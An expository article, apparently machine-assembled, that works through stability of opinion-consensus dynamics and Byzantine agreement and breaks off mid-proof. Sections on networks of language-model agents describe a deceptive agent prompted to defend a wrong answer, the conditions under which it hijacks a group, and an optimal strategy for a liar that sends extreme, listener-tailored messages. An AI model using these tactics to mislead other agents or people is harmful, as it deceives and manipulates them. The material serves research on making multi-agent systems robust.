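# Stability of consensus with deceptive or faulty agents: what theorems guarantee and what simulations and AI experiments find

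## Consensus dynamics, stability and faulty agents

An opinion dynamics is a rule by which each agent in a group changes its opinion in response to others' opinions. The agents can be people, sensors, robots or, in the most recent work, AI language models that send one another messages. Social psychologists and statisticians wrote the early rules between the 1950s and the 1970s, and control engineers later arrived at some of the same rules while looking for ways to coordinate machines. Computer scientists have worked on a related problem, in which computers must agree on one value even though some break down or send false data. Researchers in both fields study whether the agents' opinions or values stop changing, what they settle on, and how much damage a few faulty or deceptive members can do.

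### Repeated averaging

The best-known rule is repeated averaging. The social psychologist John French proposed a version of it in 1956 to measure how much power each member has over a group's opinion. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it into a procedure by which experts could merge their probability estimates, and the model usually carries DeGroot's name. Each agent i holds a number x_i and gives every agent j, itself included, a weight w_ij. No weight is negative, and the weights that one agent gives out sum to one. In every round each agent replaces its opinion with the weighted average of the opinions it hears. Written for the whole group at once, this is

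x(t+1) = W x(t),

where x(t) is the list of opinions in round t and W is the table of weights, with rows summing to one.

A three-agent example from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) illustrates the rule. The agents stand in a line. Agents 1 and 3, at the ends, each give half their weight to themselves and half to agent 2, which gives a third to each agent, including itself. We can treat each opinion as a degree of belief in some claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), with agent 1 starting at 1 and the other two at 0.

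| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.2500 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.1250 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 0.285 | 0.255 | 0.0625 |
| Limit | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

The gap halves every round, and all three agents approach 2/7. The plain average of the starting opinions is 1/3, so the network has changed the outcome. In this network the final opinion is always 2/7 of agent 1's starting opinion, plus 3/7 of agent 2's, plus 2/7 of agent 3's. French called these fractions social power, and agent 2, in the middle, has the most.

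Averaging does not always end in agreement. Two agents that give all their weight to each other swap opinions forever. If two parts of a network never listen to each other, each can settle on its own value. Proskurnikov and Tempo explain that opinions always converge when every agent gives some weight to its own opinion, and that they then reach a single value from every starting point if and only if at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

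### Equilibrium, stability and basins

An equilibrium is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines two conditions for how a group behaves after a disturbance from such a state. An equilibrium is stable if, for any chosen distance, the system stays within that distance of the equilibrium forever, provided it starts close enough. It is locally asymptotically stable if, in addition, the system converges to the equilibrium from every state close enough to it.

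An equilibrium can attract almost every path and still be unstable, because paths that start close to it may move far away before returning. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a point that moves in the plane, with distance r from the centre and angle θ, according to dr/dt = r(1 − r) and dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2). Every path that starts away from the centre ends at the equilibrium r = 1, θ = 0, but one that starts slightly past θ = 0 goes round the whole circle first.

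The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the system converges to it. If the equilibrium is stable and its basin contains every admissible starting point, it is globally asymptotically stable. Disputes about what a stability theorem has shown are often about whether the result is local or global, since a local result may apply only in a basin too small to matter in practice.

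Under repeated averaging, any state in which all agents agree is an equilibrium, whatever the shared value, so nothing pulls the group back to its earlier value after a disturbance. Agreement at a given value is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable. Suppose the three agents above have settled at 0.286 and a single error raises agent 2's value by 0.07. Averaging soon removes the disagreement but doesn't correct the error, so the group settles 0.03 higher (3/7 of 0.07) and stays there. The shifts from later errors add to this one.

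### Linearisation and Lyapunov functions

Mathematicians prove stability mostly in two ways, and one small model serves for both. Let x be the share of a large group that believes a rumour. Suppose that the rumour dies out when fewer than a quarter believe it and spreads when more do:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.25).

The equilibria are 0, 0.25 and 1.

To linearise, we replace the right-hand side near an equilibrium with a straight line and check its slope. At x = 0 the slope is −0.25, so a small share of believers shrinks. At x = 1 it is −0.75, so a small share of doubters shrinks as well. At x = 0.25 it is about +0.19, so any small departure grows. With several variables the slope becomes a matrix, and stability requires all its eigenvalues (the rates at which the system stretches or shrinks along its natural directions) to have negative real parts. When time runs in rounds, every eigenvalue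 must instead have size below one. The averaging matrix above has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6. The 1/2 is the factor by which the gap fell in each row of the table, and the 1 corresponds to a shift in the shared value, which neither grows nor shrinks.

Linearisation works because the nonlinear terms it neglects shrink faster than the linear term as x approaches the equilibrium. Expanded, the rumour equation reads −0.25x + 1.25x² − x³. At x = 0.01 the squared term is only 5% of the linear one. At x = 0.2 the two cancel, and the rumour fades at less than a sixth of the speed that the linear term alone predicts. Linearisation therefore proves local stability but does not show how large the basin of attraction is. Dahleh and colleagues point out that it cannot determine even local stability when an eigenvalue has real part zero and none has a positive real part. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt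 = x³ both have slope zero at x = 0, but x returns to zero under the first equation and moves away under the second.

The other method looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and falling along every path, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction. For the rumour, we can use V = x². Its rate of change is 2x²(1 − x)(x − 0.25), which is negative for every x between 0 and 0.25. Every start below 0.25 therefore leads to 0, which gives the size of the basin as well as proving stability. The state without believers is locally asymptotically stable, but a group that starts with 30% believers still ends with everyone believing.

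For repeated averaging, the natural choice is the gap in the last column of the table. An average can't be higher than the highest number that went into it or lower than the lowest, so the gap never grows, and in a suitably connected network it falls to zero. The gap measures only disagreement, so it is zero whenever the agents share a value, whatever that value is.

### Four meanings of "approximate equilibrium"

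"Approximate equilibrium" and "roughly converged" can each mean any of four things, which need separate evidence: change has nearly stopped, the system has a displaced equilibrium, a noisy process stays within a band, or the agents approximately agree.

Near-zero change is the easiest to observe, because two successive rounds are enough. If two agents start at 0.2 and 0.6 and each moves up by 0.001 a round until it reaches 1, a ten-round experiment records a movement of only 0.01 and the agents appear to have settled. But they stop only at 1, hundreds of rounds later. They stay 0.4 apart for the first 400 rounds, and neither stays within a narrow band. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) generalises this. If each step raises the group's mean by an expected amount b above zero, then after T steps the mean has risen by Tb or has reached the top of the scale, however small b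 is.

When a theorem's assumption holds only approximately, the real system may have an equilibrium near the predicted one, called a displaced equilibrium. An agent exactly at this point does not move, but the equilibrium may be unstable. Suppose a theorem predicts an equilibrium at 0.50, but the real one is at 0.55, and each round multiplies an agent's distance from 0.55 by ten, with values kept between 0 and 1. An agent at 0.50 jumps to 0.05 in one round. Two agents that start at 0.54 and 0.56 end at 0 and 1, so they do not agree. All three agents move far from both the predicted and the real equilibrium, although the prediction was off by only 0.05.

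A noisy process can keep changing forever while staying within a narrow range. For example, if every agent draws a new random opinion between 0.4 and 0.6 in each round, the group always stays in that range, but the rule has no equilibrium because opinions keep changing. Each agent's opinion moves by about 0.07 per round on average. Two agents in the same round differ by about the same amount, which is too much for agreement within 0.01.

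Approximate agreement is a state in which all honest agents' values lie within a stated tolerance of each other, though the values may keep changing. For example, thermometers that start with the same reading and all add one degree every round always agree, but their readings never settle and eventually leave any fixed range. Computer scientists define the corresponding task more strictly. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) requires every correct process to eventually decide on a value. Any two decisions must lie within the tolerance, and each must lie within the range of the correct processes' starting values. *Fast Multidimensional Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (2018) discusses this task alongside asymptotic consensus, in which the values converge to a common limit and no agent has to announce a decision.

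Simulation studies often use looser measures of consensus. Dhayalkar counted a simulated population of 10,000 as having reached consensus when the standard deviation of its opinions fell below 0.12. A population with 9,900 agents at 1 and 100 at 0 would meet that threshold, with a standard deviation just under 0.10, even though the 100 disagree with the rest as much as the scale allows. The measure is reasonable for describing a population as a whole, but it cannot replace a guarantee about every honest agent.

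### Kinds of faulty agent

Faulty behaviour varies widely in severity, and a result about one kind may not apply to a worse one. A stubborn agent, which need not be wrong or ill-intentioned, always gives some weight to its initial opinion. A fully stubborn agent never changes its opinion, which in the averaging model means it puts all its weight on itself. If agent 3 in the example above is fully stubborn at 1 and the other two start at 0, both converge to 1.

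Random errors are not aimed at any particular outcome, and an agent that misreads a message or makes a mistake in reasoning may later recover. Models of truthful and false agents describe these errors with a slip rate, the probability per update that a truthful agent turns false even though all its neighbours are truthful. This rate is one of the parameters in mean-field equations, which track the fractions of truthful and false agents in a very large population.

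A deceptive agent chooses its messages to reach a goal. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) built one by giving a language model a randomly chosen wrong answer, presenting it as the model's own belief, and instructing the model to keep defending it and rebut its peers. The attacker must follow the same message format and turn order as the other agents, and it cannot rewrite their instructions. In their equations, the researchers treat it as a fully stubborn agent whose rhetoric affects the others only through the weight they give it.

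A Byzantine agent may send any message at any time, including the most harmful one. The term comes from distributed computing, where the mildest fault is a crash, after which the machine stops participating. *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026) models a Byzantine fault as a worst-case adversary that controls everything the machine does. Such an agent could tell one neighbour 0 and another 1, or alternate between the two values to keep the group from settling. Because it could also imitate stubbornness, error or goal-directed deceit, a theorem that covers Byzantine agents covers these milder kinds too, within the same limits on how many agents are faulty. Such a theorem usually places stronger requirements on the network and needs a special update rule, such as a trimming filter, by which an agent discards the most extreme values it received before it updates. The converse does not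 hold, so a group that has withstood a stubborn agent in a test may still fail against one that varies its messages.

### Networks of language models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A developer turns it into an agent by adding standing instructions and a record of the conversation so far. In a network of agents, a link from A to B means the software pastes A's message into B's next prompt. In the experiments of Abedini and colleagues, each agent first answers a multiple-choice question alone, then reads its neighbours' messages and answers again, for ten rounds. The researchers fit the weights to the record afterwards, and the agents themselves do not compute an average.

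Researchers also have to extract each agent's opinion from text. Abedini and colleagues instruct each agent to state, in a tagged part of its reply, a probability for every answer option, for example 0.8 for one option and small amounts for the other four. Dhayalkar asks for a two-digit number between 00 and 99, then averages the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and divides by 99. A model that puts 60% on "80" and 40% on "20" gets an opinion of 0.57. This avoids the randomness of relying on the one number the model writes, and repeated readings differ by at most 0.005, but the single figure doesn't show that the model's probability was split between two answers. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, let the agents write freely and score each message by sentiment analysis, an automatic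 rating of how favourable a text is.

These readings can change independently. Agents can come to sound equally favourable while still disagreeing on the facts, and the probability a model states may differ from its internal one. Short runs can also miss slow change. Abedini and colleagues report that their groups usually reached a steady state in fewer than ten rounds, which is good evidence that fast change had ended, but a run of that length could not rule out a drift of 0.001 per round.

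### Agreement and correctness

Agents can agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose the claim in the three-agent example is true. Agent 1 was right at the start, but after four rounds its opinion had moved most of the way to 0.286, even though every agent averaged correctly.

Besides agreement, computer scientists require validity, a condition that limits which values the group may settle on. The usual version requires only that if all honest parties propose the same value, the group must choose it. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) shows how weak this can be when sensors measure a temperature. Honest readings always differ a little, so the condition never applies, and the group may settle on a temperature that a corrupted sensor proposed. A stricter condition requires the result to lie within the range of the honest starting values. Corrupted sensors then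 can't move the result outside that range, but the condition offers no protection when the honest agents themselves start out wrong.

In groups of language models, even the agents' starting opinions may have little effect on the opinion the group reaches. Yazici and colleagues found that their agents typically reached consensus and that disagreement decayed exponentially, much as it does under averaging, but the final opinion depended mainly on the subject and the models' biases. Dhayalkar tested groups of twelve agents on common misconceptions. Groups running Qwen2.5-7B ended with an average belief of 0.73 in the false claims, compared with 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. All the models in that study have 9 billion parameters or fewer, far below the largest current systems, so the figures may not apply to those larger systems.

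## Guarantees for averaging agents when some are stubborn or lie

### One fully stubborn agent among averagers

Repeated averaging offers no protection against a member that never moves. Suppose two honest agents start at 0, a liar stays at 1, and each honest agent gives a third of its weight to each of the three, itself included. Both honest agents then follow

x(t+1) = (2/3) x(t) + 1/3.

Their opinions run 0, 0.33, 0.56, 0.70, 0.80 and approach 1.

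The honest agents all end up with the liar's opinion in any network where the liar is the only fully stubborn agent and its influence reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Once opinions have stopped changing, the honest agent furthest from the liar's value holds an average of the opinions it hears. None of those is further away, so all of them must be equally far away, and so must the opinions that those agents hear in turn. Tracing the influences back in this way eventually leads to the liar, whose distance is zero, so the largest distance must be zero too. A liar in this position needs neither competence nor reputation, as Abedini and colleagues point out, as long as it insists on its opinion and the others are willing to give up theirs.

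The weight that honest agents give the liar affects only how fast they approach the liar's value. In a fully connected group where each honest agent gives the liar a weight of 1%, their distance from that value shrinks by 1% a round and takes 69 rounds to halve.

Two fully stubborn agents with different opinions make agreement impossible, but the other agents' opinions still settle. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, an agent gives a third of its weight to itself and a third to each of two stubborn neighbours, and its opinion ends halfway between theirs.

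### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule in which each agent keeps some weight on its initial opinion, or prior. Agent i moves to

x_i(t+1) = γ_i u_i + (1 − γ_i) × (weighted average of the opinions it hears in round t),

where u_i is its prior and γ_i, between 0 and 1, is its stubbornness. With γ_i = 0 the agent is a pure averager, and with γ_i = 1 it is fully stubborn. For the whole group the rule reads

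x(t+1) = (I − Γ) W x(t) + Γ u,

where Γ is the table with the γ_i on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. At an equilibrium x* the two sides show the same opinions, and solving for them gives

x* = [I − (I − Γ) W]⁻¹ Γ u.

Each final opinion is a weighted average of the priors, so nobody ends outside the range in which the group began.

In this model there is no difference between local and global stability. Let d(t) = x(t) − x* be the group's displacement from equilibrium. Subtracting the equilibrium equation from the update leaves

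d(t+1) = (I − Γ) W d(t).

Doubling the initial displacement from equilibrium doubles every later displacement, so if small displacements die out, large ones do too, at the same rate. The rumour model had a limited basin of attraction because its nonlinear terms dominated at some distance from the equilibrium, but the averaging model has no nonlinear terms.

Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that displacements shrink to zero if and only if every agent either puts some weight on its prior or hears, directly or through others, an agent that does. Each time a displacement passes through an agent that puts weight on its prior, part of it disappears. In a network where every agent can influence every other, one such agent is enough, however small that weight is.

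Now let the two honest agents from the first example put a weight of 0.2 on their priors, which are 0:

x(t+1) = 0.8 × [(2/3) x(t) + 1/3] + 0.2 × 0 = 0.533 x(t) + 0.267.

The equilibrium is 0.267/0.467, or 4/7, and the distance to it shrinks by a factor of 0.533 per round.

| Round | Pure averagers | With weight 0.2 on the prior | Distance to 4/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.305 |
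| 2 | 0.556 | 0.409 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.485 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.046 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0 |

The honest agents do not fully adopt the falsehood, but they still end more than halfway to it. If they put weight γ on their priors, they end at (1 − γ)/(1 + 2γ). To end at 0.1, they would have to put three quarters of their weight on their priors, and would then also learn little from each other.

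The guarantee assumes fixed priors. If a misread message moves the honest agents away from 4/7, they return to it, but if the liar changes its claim from 1 to 0.5, the equilibrium moves to 2/7 and they converge there instead. Proskurnikov and Tempo use this point to explain why pure averaging with fully stubborn agents is not asymptotically stable, yet the same group written in Friedkin–Johnsen form is. The results differ because a change in a stubborn agent's opinion counts as a disturbance in the pure averaging model, whereas that opinion is a constant in the Friedkin–Johnsen form.

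The stubbornness must also stay constant. In *Intransigence or compromise*, Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) studied a series of discussions in which it can change. The group votes after each discussion, and an agent whose opinion is too far from the median refuses to move in the next one. In their example, one agent starts at 1 and four start at 0, all with equal weights and a stubbornness of 0.1. Repeated discussions bring everyone to 5/7 under the voting rule, instead of the average of 1/5 they would reach without it. If the permitted distance is 0.5, for example, the lone dissenter stays at 1 during the first discussion and pulls the others to 9/14. The dissenter is then close enough to the median to start compromising, and all five settle on their new average. Wang and colleagues prove that opinions in this model always converge in a fixed network where everyone can influence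 everyone, but their guarantee of consensus requires the permitted distance to be at least half the range of the starting opinions.

### The liar's position in the network

Abedini and colleagues, who found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits conversations among some language models better than others, give each agent a further kind of resistance. Besides its stubbornness γ, an agent keeps a share α of its current opinion when it listens to its peers. At equilibrium the two combine into one number,

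ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α],

the weight of peers in the agent's final opinion. The prior gets the remaining 1 − ψ. If γ is zero, ψ equals 1 for every α below 1. Reluctance to change one's current opinion therefore only delays capture unless the agent also has some attachment to its prior.

The researchers solve the model for a fully connected group and for a star, in which the outer agents (the leaves) exchange messages only with a central hub. The table gives their solutions when all honest agents have the same ψ. Here s_i is agent i's prior, s_a is the liar's opinion, and w is the weight that honest agents give the liar. The sums add the honest agents' priors, each multiplied by its weight w_j. If the liar is a leaf of a star, w is the weight the hub gives it, and the sum covers the honest leaves. The last column assumes ψ = 0.8, w = 0.2, honest priors of 0 and a liar's opinion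 of 1.

| Liar's position | Final opinion of honest agent i | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | (1 − ψ)s_i + ψ s_a | 0.80 |
| Fully connected group | (1 − ψ)s_i + ψM, where M = [w s_a + (1 − ψ) Σ w_j s_j] / [1 − ψ(1 − w)] | 0.44 |
| Leaf of a star | Hub: h = [(1 − ψ)s_h + ψ w s_a + ψ(1 − ψ) Σ w_j s_j] / [1 − ψ²(1 − w)]; other leaves: (1 − ψ)s_i + ψh | Hub 0.33, leaves 0.26 |

A liar at the hub doesn't compete with other agents for the leaves' attention, so the formula for its influence doesn't include w. A liar on a leaf can reach the other leaves only through the hub, so its influence on them is weakened first by the hub's attachment to its own prior and then by each leaf's attachment to its own.

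Abedini and colleagues count a group as hijacked when the liar's opinion makes up more than half of the group's average final opinion, which includes the liar's own. For six agents and ψ = 0.8, a liar in a fully connected group needs a weight above 0.17 to hijack it, and a liar on a leaf needs more than 0.35 of the hub's attention. A liar at the hub succeeds whenever ψ exceeds 0.4.

Adding honest agents to a fully connected group makes hijacking harder. When everyone splits attention equally, a liar's share of the outcome falls toward zero as the group grows. But its share levels off above zero if it keeps a fixed weight, for example by writing more persuasively. With ψ = 0.8, a fixed weight of 0.2 is enough to hijack a group of six but not one of twelve, while a weight above 0.25 is enough at any size. In a star network, a liar at the hub keeps a share close to ψ however many leaves there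 are.

Stubbornness also keeps honest agents from agreeing, as the formula for the fully connected group shows. Two honest agents whose priors differ by 0.5 settle 0.5 × (1 − ψ) apart, or 0.1 in this example. The equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable, but the honest agents never come within 0.05 of each other. The model also treats stubborn agents the same whether they are right or wrong, so an honest but mistaken member with a high γ distorts the outcome much as a liar does.

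### How a liar with a target chooses its messages

So far the liar has repeated the opinion it wants others to adopt, but it can often persuade them faster by stating a different one. *What is the optimal way to lie?* (Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram, 2025) treats the choice of what to say as a control problem. Opinions range from −1 to 1, and the liar has a fixed target and can state a different opinion to each listener. The listeners average what they hear and take the liar's messages at face value. At each short time step, the liar picks the messages that bring the group's opinions closest to the target, measured by average squared distance. Most versions of the model also penalize some aspect of lying.

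Without a penalty, the liar sends the message that would put the listener exactly on target in the next step, if such a message is permitted. Otherwise, it sends the one that moves the listener furthest toward the target. Suppose the target is 0.2 and a listener at −0.5 moves a tenth of the way toward whatever the liar says. Only a message of 6.5 would bring the listener to 0.2 in one step, but the highest permitted opinion is 1, so the liar says 1. The listener moves by 0.15, more than twice the 0.07 it would have moved if the liar had stated its true opinion. A listener at 0.6 hears −1 instead.

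In a simulation with 50 agents, the liar told almost everyone 1 or −1, depending on which side of the target each agent was on, and switched to its true opinion once the group was close. Lying affected only how fast the group reached the target in this simulation, because a liar that always stated its target would be a fully stubborn agent among averagers and would also have brought everyone there eventually.

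Penalties might restrain such an agent. When the penalty for telling different people different things was large enough, the liar told everyone −1, because more of the listeners were above the target than below it. When each additional lie was penalized, it concentrated on two to four of the ten listeners at a time. It made little effort to influence the listener furthest from its target and let the others pull that one in. The liar failed when it was penalized strongly enough for changing its stated opinion in ways an honest agent would not, and it ended up agreeing with a consensus away from its target. If agents ignore opinions too far from their own, extreme messages have no effect, so the liar has to stay just within range of each listener. In most of the calculations, the liar optimizes only one step ahead, and Glendinning and colleagues note that the resulting strategy is typically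 not the best possible over the whole period.

Such messages differ from random noise in two ways. They depend on the listener's current opinion, and they all push toward the same place. Glendinning and colleagues show the effect of the second difference in a version of their model for very large populations, where every encounter also adds a random error with mean zero. If agents are equally open to influence whatever their opinion, the errors cancel out of the equation for the honest agents' average opinion m, which becomes

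dm/dt = k (target − m),

with a positive constant k that depends on the liar's influence. The noise spreads individual opinions out but leaves the average alone, while the lie takes the average all the way to the target. Even a small constant push matters. If independent errors of 0.01 hit a group's shared value in each of 100 rounds, they typically add up to about 0.1. A push of 0.01 that always points the same way adds up to 1.

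### Byzantine agents and the bound N ≥ 3B + 1

A Byzantine agent may have no target and only want to prevent agreement. In the three-agent example with pure averagers, it could tell one honest agent 0 and the other 1 in every round, and their values would settle at 1/3 and 2/3. It could also tell both of them 0 in one round and 1 in the next, and keep alternating. Their values would then end up moving together between 0.4 and 0.6 without settling.

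No other update rule could give three agents a better guarantee. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied the problem in 1982 as one of generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Anand and Pappas (2026) state the central result in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Suppose N agents, B of them Byzantine, exchange messages in synchronised rounds, every agent can reach every other, and each recipient knows who sent a message. Then an algorithm that guarantees exact agreement exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1.

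Agreement can therefore fail even when most agents are honest, as an example with three agents shows. Agent 1 starts at 0 and agent 2 at 1. Agent 3 is Byzantine and tells each of them that it shares their value. Agent 1 hears 0 from agent 3 and 1 from agent 2, so it can't rule out that agent 2 is the liar. In that case the honest agents would be 1 and 3, both starting at 0, and validity would require them to choose 0. Agent 2 has the same reason to choose 1, so agents 1 and 2 don't agree. Further rounds don't help, because agent 3 can keep acting as if it started at 0 when talking to agent 1 and at 1 when talking to agent 2.

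Exact agreement takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages. In 1986, Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and three co-authors relaxed the goal to approximate agreement, which agents can reach by repeatedly averaging the values left after a trimming filter.

### The trimming filter on seven values

For example, a group of seven agents with two Byzantine members just satisfies the bound. The five honest agents hold the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. One honest agent updates as follows.

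1. It lists the values from all seven agents, its own included. Both Byzantine agents have sent it 1, so the sorted list is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1, 1.
2. It removes the two smallest values, 0.2 and 0.3.
3. It removes the two largest, 1 and 1.
4. It averages the remaining 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and moves to 0.5.

The agent needs only an upper limit on the number of Byzantine agents, not their identities. The Byzantine agents can still move the result away from the honest average of 0.4, but they cannot push it outside the honest range, because their values survive the trimming only if they fall between honest ones.

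The Byzantine agents may tell another honest agent 0 and 0. Its list is then 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, and it moves to 0.3. These are the two worst cases, so after one round all honest agents lie between 0.3 and 0.5. The gap between the highest and lowest falls from 0.4 to at most 0.2. In general, any two honest agents' trimmed lists share the middle honest value, so the gap falls by at least a third every round, whatever the Byzantine agents send.

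With six agents, a shared value is no longer guaranteed. Suppose two honest agents hold 0, two hold 1, and the two Byzantine agents report to each honest agent the value it already holds. An agent at 0 then has the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Trimming leaves 0 and 0, so it stays at 0. An agent at 1 stays at 1 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree.

Anand and Pappas trim the whole list, as in this example. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) trims only the values an agent receives and always keeps the agent's own value in the average.

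Both versions handle an expert's value the same way as a liar's. If one honest agent out of seven knows that a claim is true and starts at 1 while the rest start at 0, the others discard its value every time, and it soon joins them at 0. Plain averaging with equal weights would at least have moved the group to 1/7.

### Networks with missing links

When some agents cannot hear each other, counting heads is no longer sufficient. Vaidya and colleagues found the exact condition for rules in which each agent uses only its own value and the latest values from its direct neighbours. Divide the agents in any way into four sets: F, with at most B members, who may be the faulty ones; L and R, each with at least one member; and C, which holds the rest and may be empty. The network passes if, for every such division, at least one of these statements is true:

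- some agent in L hears at least B + 1 agents in C and R together;
- some agent in R hears at least B + 1 agents in C and L together.

Suppose a network fails the condition for some division. Let everyone in L start at 0, everyone in R at 1, and everyone in C in between. The agents in F report a value below 0 to L and a value above 1 to R. Each member of L hears from at most B agents in C and R. It cannot safely move up, because those agents could all be liars, and it cannot safely move down, because the liars could instead be the agents in F. It therefore stays at 0. Members of R stay at 1 for the same reason, so the group never agrees.

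The condition implies that N ≥ 3B + 1 and that every agent hears at least 2B + 1 others, but these two requirements are not sufficient. Vaidya and colleagues give an example with seven agents arranged in a ring, each sending to the next five. With two faulty agents, this network meets both requirements but fails the condition, even though every agent hears all but one of the others. To see why, number the agents 0 to 6, let 5 and 6 be faulty, and put 0 and 2 in L and 1, 3 and 4 in R. From R, agent 0 hears only 3 and 4, and agent 2 hears only 1 and 4. Agents in R can hear at most two agents from L, because L has only two members, so no agent in either group hears the required three from the other.

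Another of their examples is a cube, with an agent at each of its eight corners and links along the edges. If the cube is split into a top and a bottom half, each agent has only one neighbour in the other half. Tolerating one Byzantine agent requires some agent to have two, so no rule of this simple kind can work on the cube. More elaborate algorithms, which let agents use more than their neighbours' latest values, can work because the cube is connected well enough for them.

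Checking the condition is laborious. Anand and Pappas checked every division of their network, and the number of ways to assign N agents to the four sets grows as 4^N, which is about a trillion for 20 agents.

Vaidya and colleagues prove that their trimming rule works on any network that passes this test. The honest agents' values stay within their starting range, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks to zero. The guaranteed speed can be very low, though actual runs may be much faster. For example, if honest influence takes four rounds to spread through the network and each agent gives a weight of one third to every value it keeps, the proof guarantees only that the gap shrinks by at least 1/162 of its size every four rounds.

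### Existence theorems and theorems about a given rule

The bound N ≥ 3B + 1 concerns whether any suitable algorithm exists. Anand and Pappas write that it "does not assert that an arbitrary update policy achieves agreement". The Friedkin–Johnsen results and the convergence proof for the trimming rule instead describe what happens when agents follow a particular rule. Researchers often prove existence by building an algorithm, as *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) does for choices between two values, but the guarantee then applies only to that algorithm. Having enough honest members does not by itself guarantee agreement in a group that follows a different rule.

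Plain averaging can fail even when the number of liars is far inside the bound. One liar among a hundred agents can draw the other 99 to its own value by never moving. The median can also fail, although it seems at least as cautious as trimming because it discards everything except the middle value. In the earlier example of seven agents, two of them Byzantine, suppose three honest agents hold 0 and two hold 1. The Byzantine pair again repeats to each agent its own value. An agent at 0 sees five zeros and two ones, so its median is 0. An agent at 1 sees three zeros and four ones, so its median is 1, and no honest agent ever moves. Under the trimming rule, the agents at 1 would have kept 0, 1 and 1 and moved to 0.67, and the gap would have continued to close.

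Instructing agents to reach agreement doesn't give them a rule that guarantees it. Anand and Pappas found that prompted language models often failed to agree even when conditions were well within the bound, and sometimes even without any Byzantine agent. Adding a trimming filter helped in their fully connected groups. When the bound isn't met, for any given algorithm, some adversary can prevent agreement. Agents may still agree in practice, because a real adversary may be less capable or, as in their experiments, may have to send everyone the same value.

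Adapting a filter to language can also change what a theorem covers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard a limited number of those that score below its own. Under a network condition similar to the one above, they prove that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, and that the filtering doesn't split the network. The language model then writes a new answer from those that remain, but the proof doesn't cover that new answer.

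## A theorem that an all-truthful network is stable, and the condition it leaves out

In the averaging models, an opinion is a number that can move by any amount. An agent answering a factual question can only be right, be wrong or say "I don't know", and a wrong answer can spread to agents that had the right one. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, study groups in which each language model has only some of the documents and receives its neighbours' answers. Their epidemic-like model extends one they proposed in April 2025. The April model's main stability theorem states that an all-truthful network is locally asymptotically stable, so a small outbreak of errors should die out. But the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee this, because they require false agents to recover but not to recover faster than they mislead others.

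### Agents that are truthful, false or undecided

In the April model every agent is truthful (T), hallucinating (H), which here means giving a wrong answer, or in a "don't know" state (D). The researchers classify the agents using the correct answer, which the agents do not have. An agent that hears l neighbours switches between states with probabilities that depend on those neighbours' states. For example, κ_TH(l, i, j) is the probability that a truthful agent starts hallucinating when i of those l neighbours are truthful, j are hallucinating and the rest don't know. The probabilities can also depend on a setting such as the permitted message length, which we can hold fixed.

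A hundred agents with three states each have 3^100 possible combinations, so the researchers use a mean-field model. It tracks only the fractions ρ_T, ρ_H and ρ_D, separately for each number of neighbours, and treats an agent's neighbours as independent random draws. Let θ_T, θ_H and θ_D be the chances that a randomly chosen link comes from an agent in each state. The average rate at which truthful agents turn false is then

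G_TH = Σ κ_TH(l, i, j) × [l! / (i! j! (l−i−j)!)] × θ_T^i θ_H^j θ_D^(l−i−j),

where the sum runs over all possible i and j. The other rates have the same form. The false fraction grows by what flows in and shrinks by what flows out:

dρ_H/dt = G_TH ρ_T + G_DH ρ_D − (G_HT + G_HD) ρ_H.

The theorem has three assumptions.

- **A1.** A truthful agent whose neighbours are all truthful stays truthful: κ_TH(l, l, 0) = κ_TD(l, l, 0) = 0. The slip rate is therefore zero.
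- **A2.** A false or undecided agent whose neighbours are all truthful has some chance of becoming truthful: κ_HT(l, l, 0) > 0 and κ_DT(l, l, 0) > 0.
- **A3.** This restricts how the fractions may differ between agents with different numbers of neighbours. The proof uses it to treat θ_H and θ_D as small when nearly everyone is truthful.

Under these assumptions, according to the theorem, the state with ρ_T = 1 for every l is locally asymptotically stable.

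### The Lyapunov proof

The proof takes the share of agents that are not truthful as its Lyapunov function:

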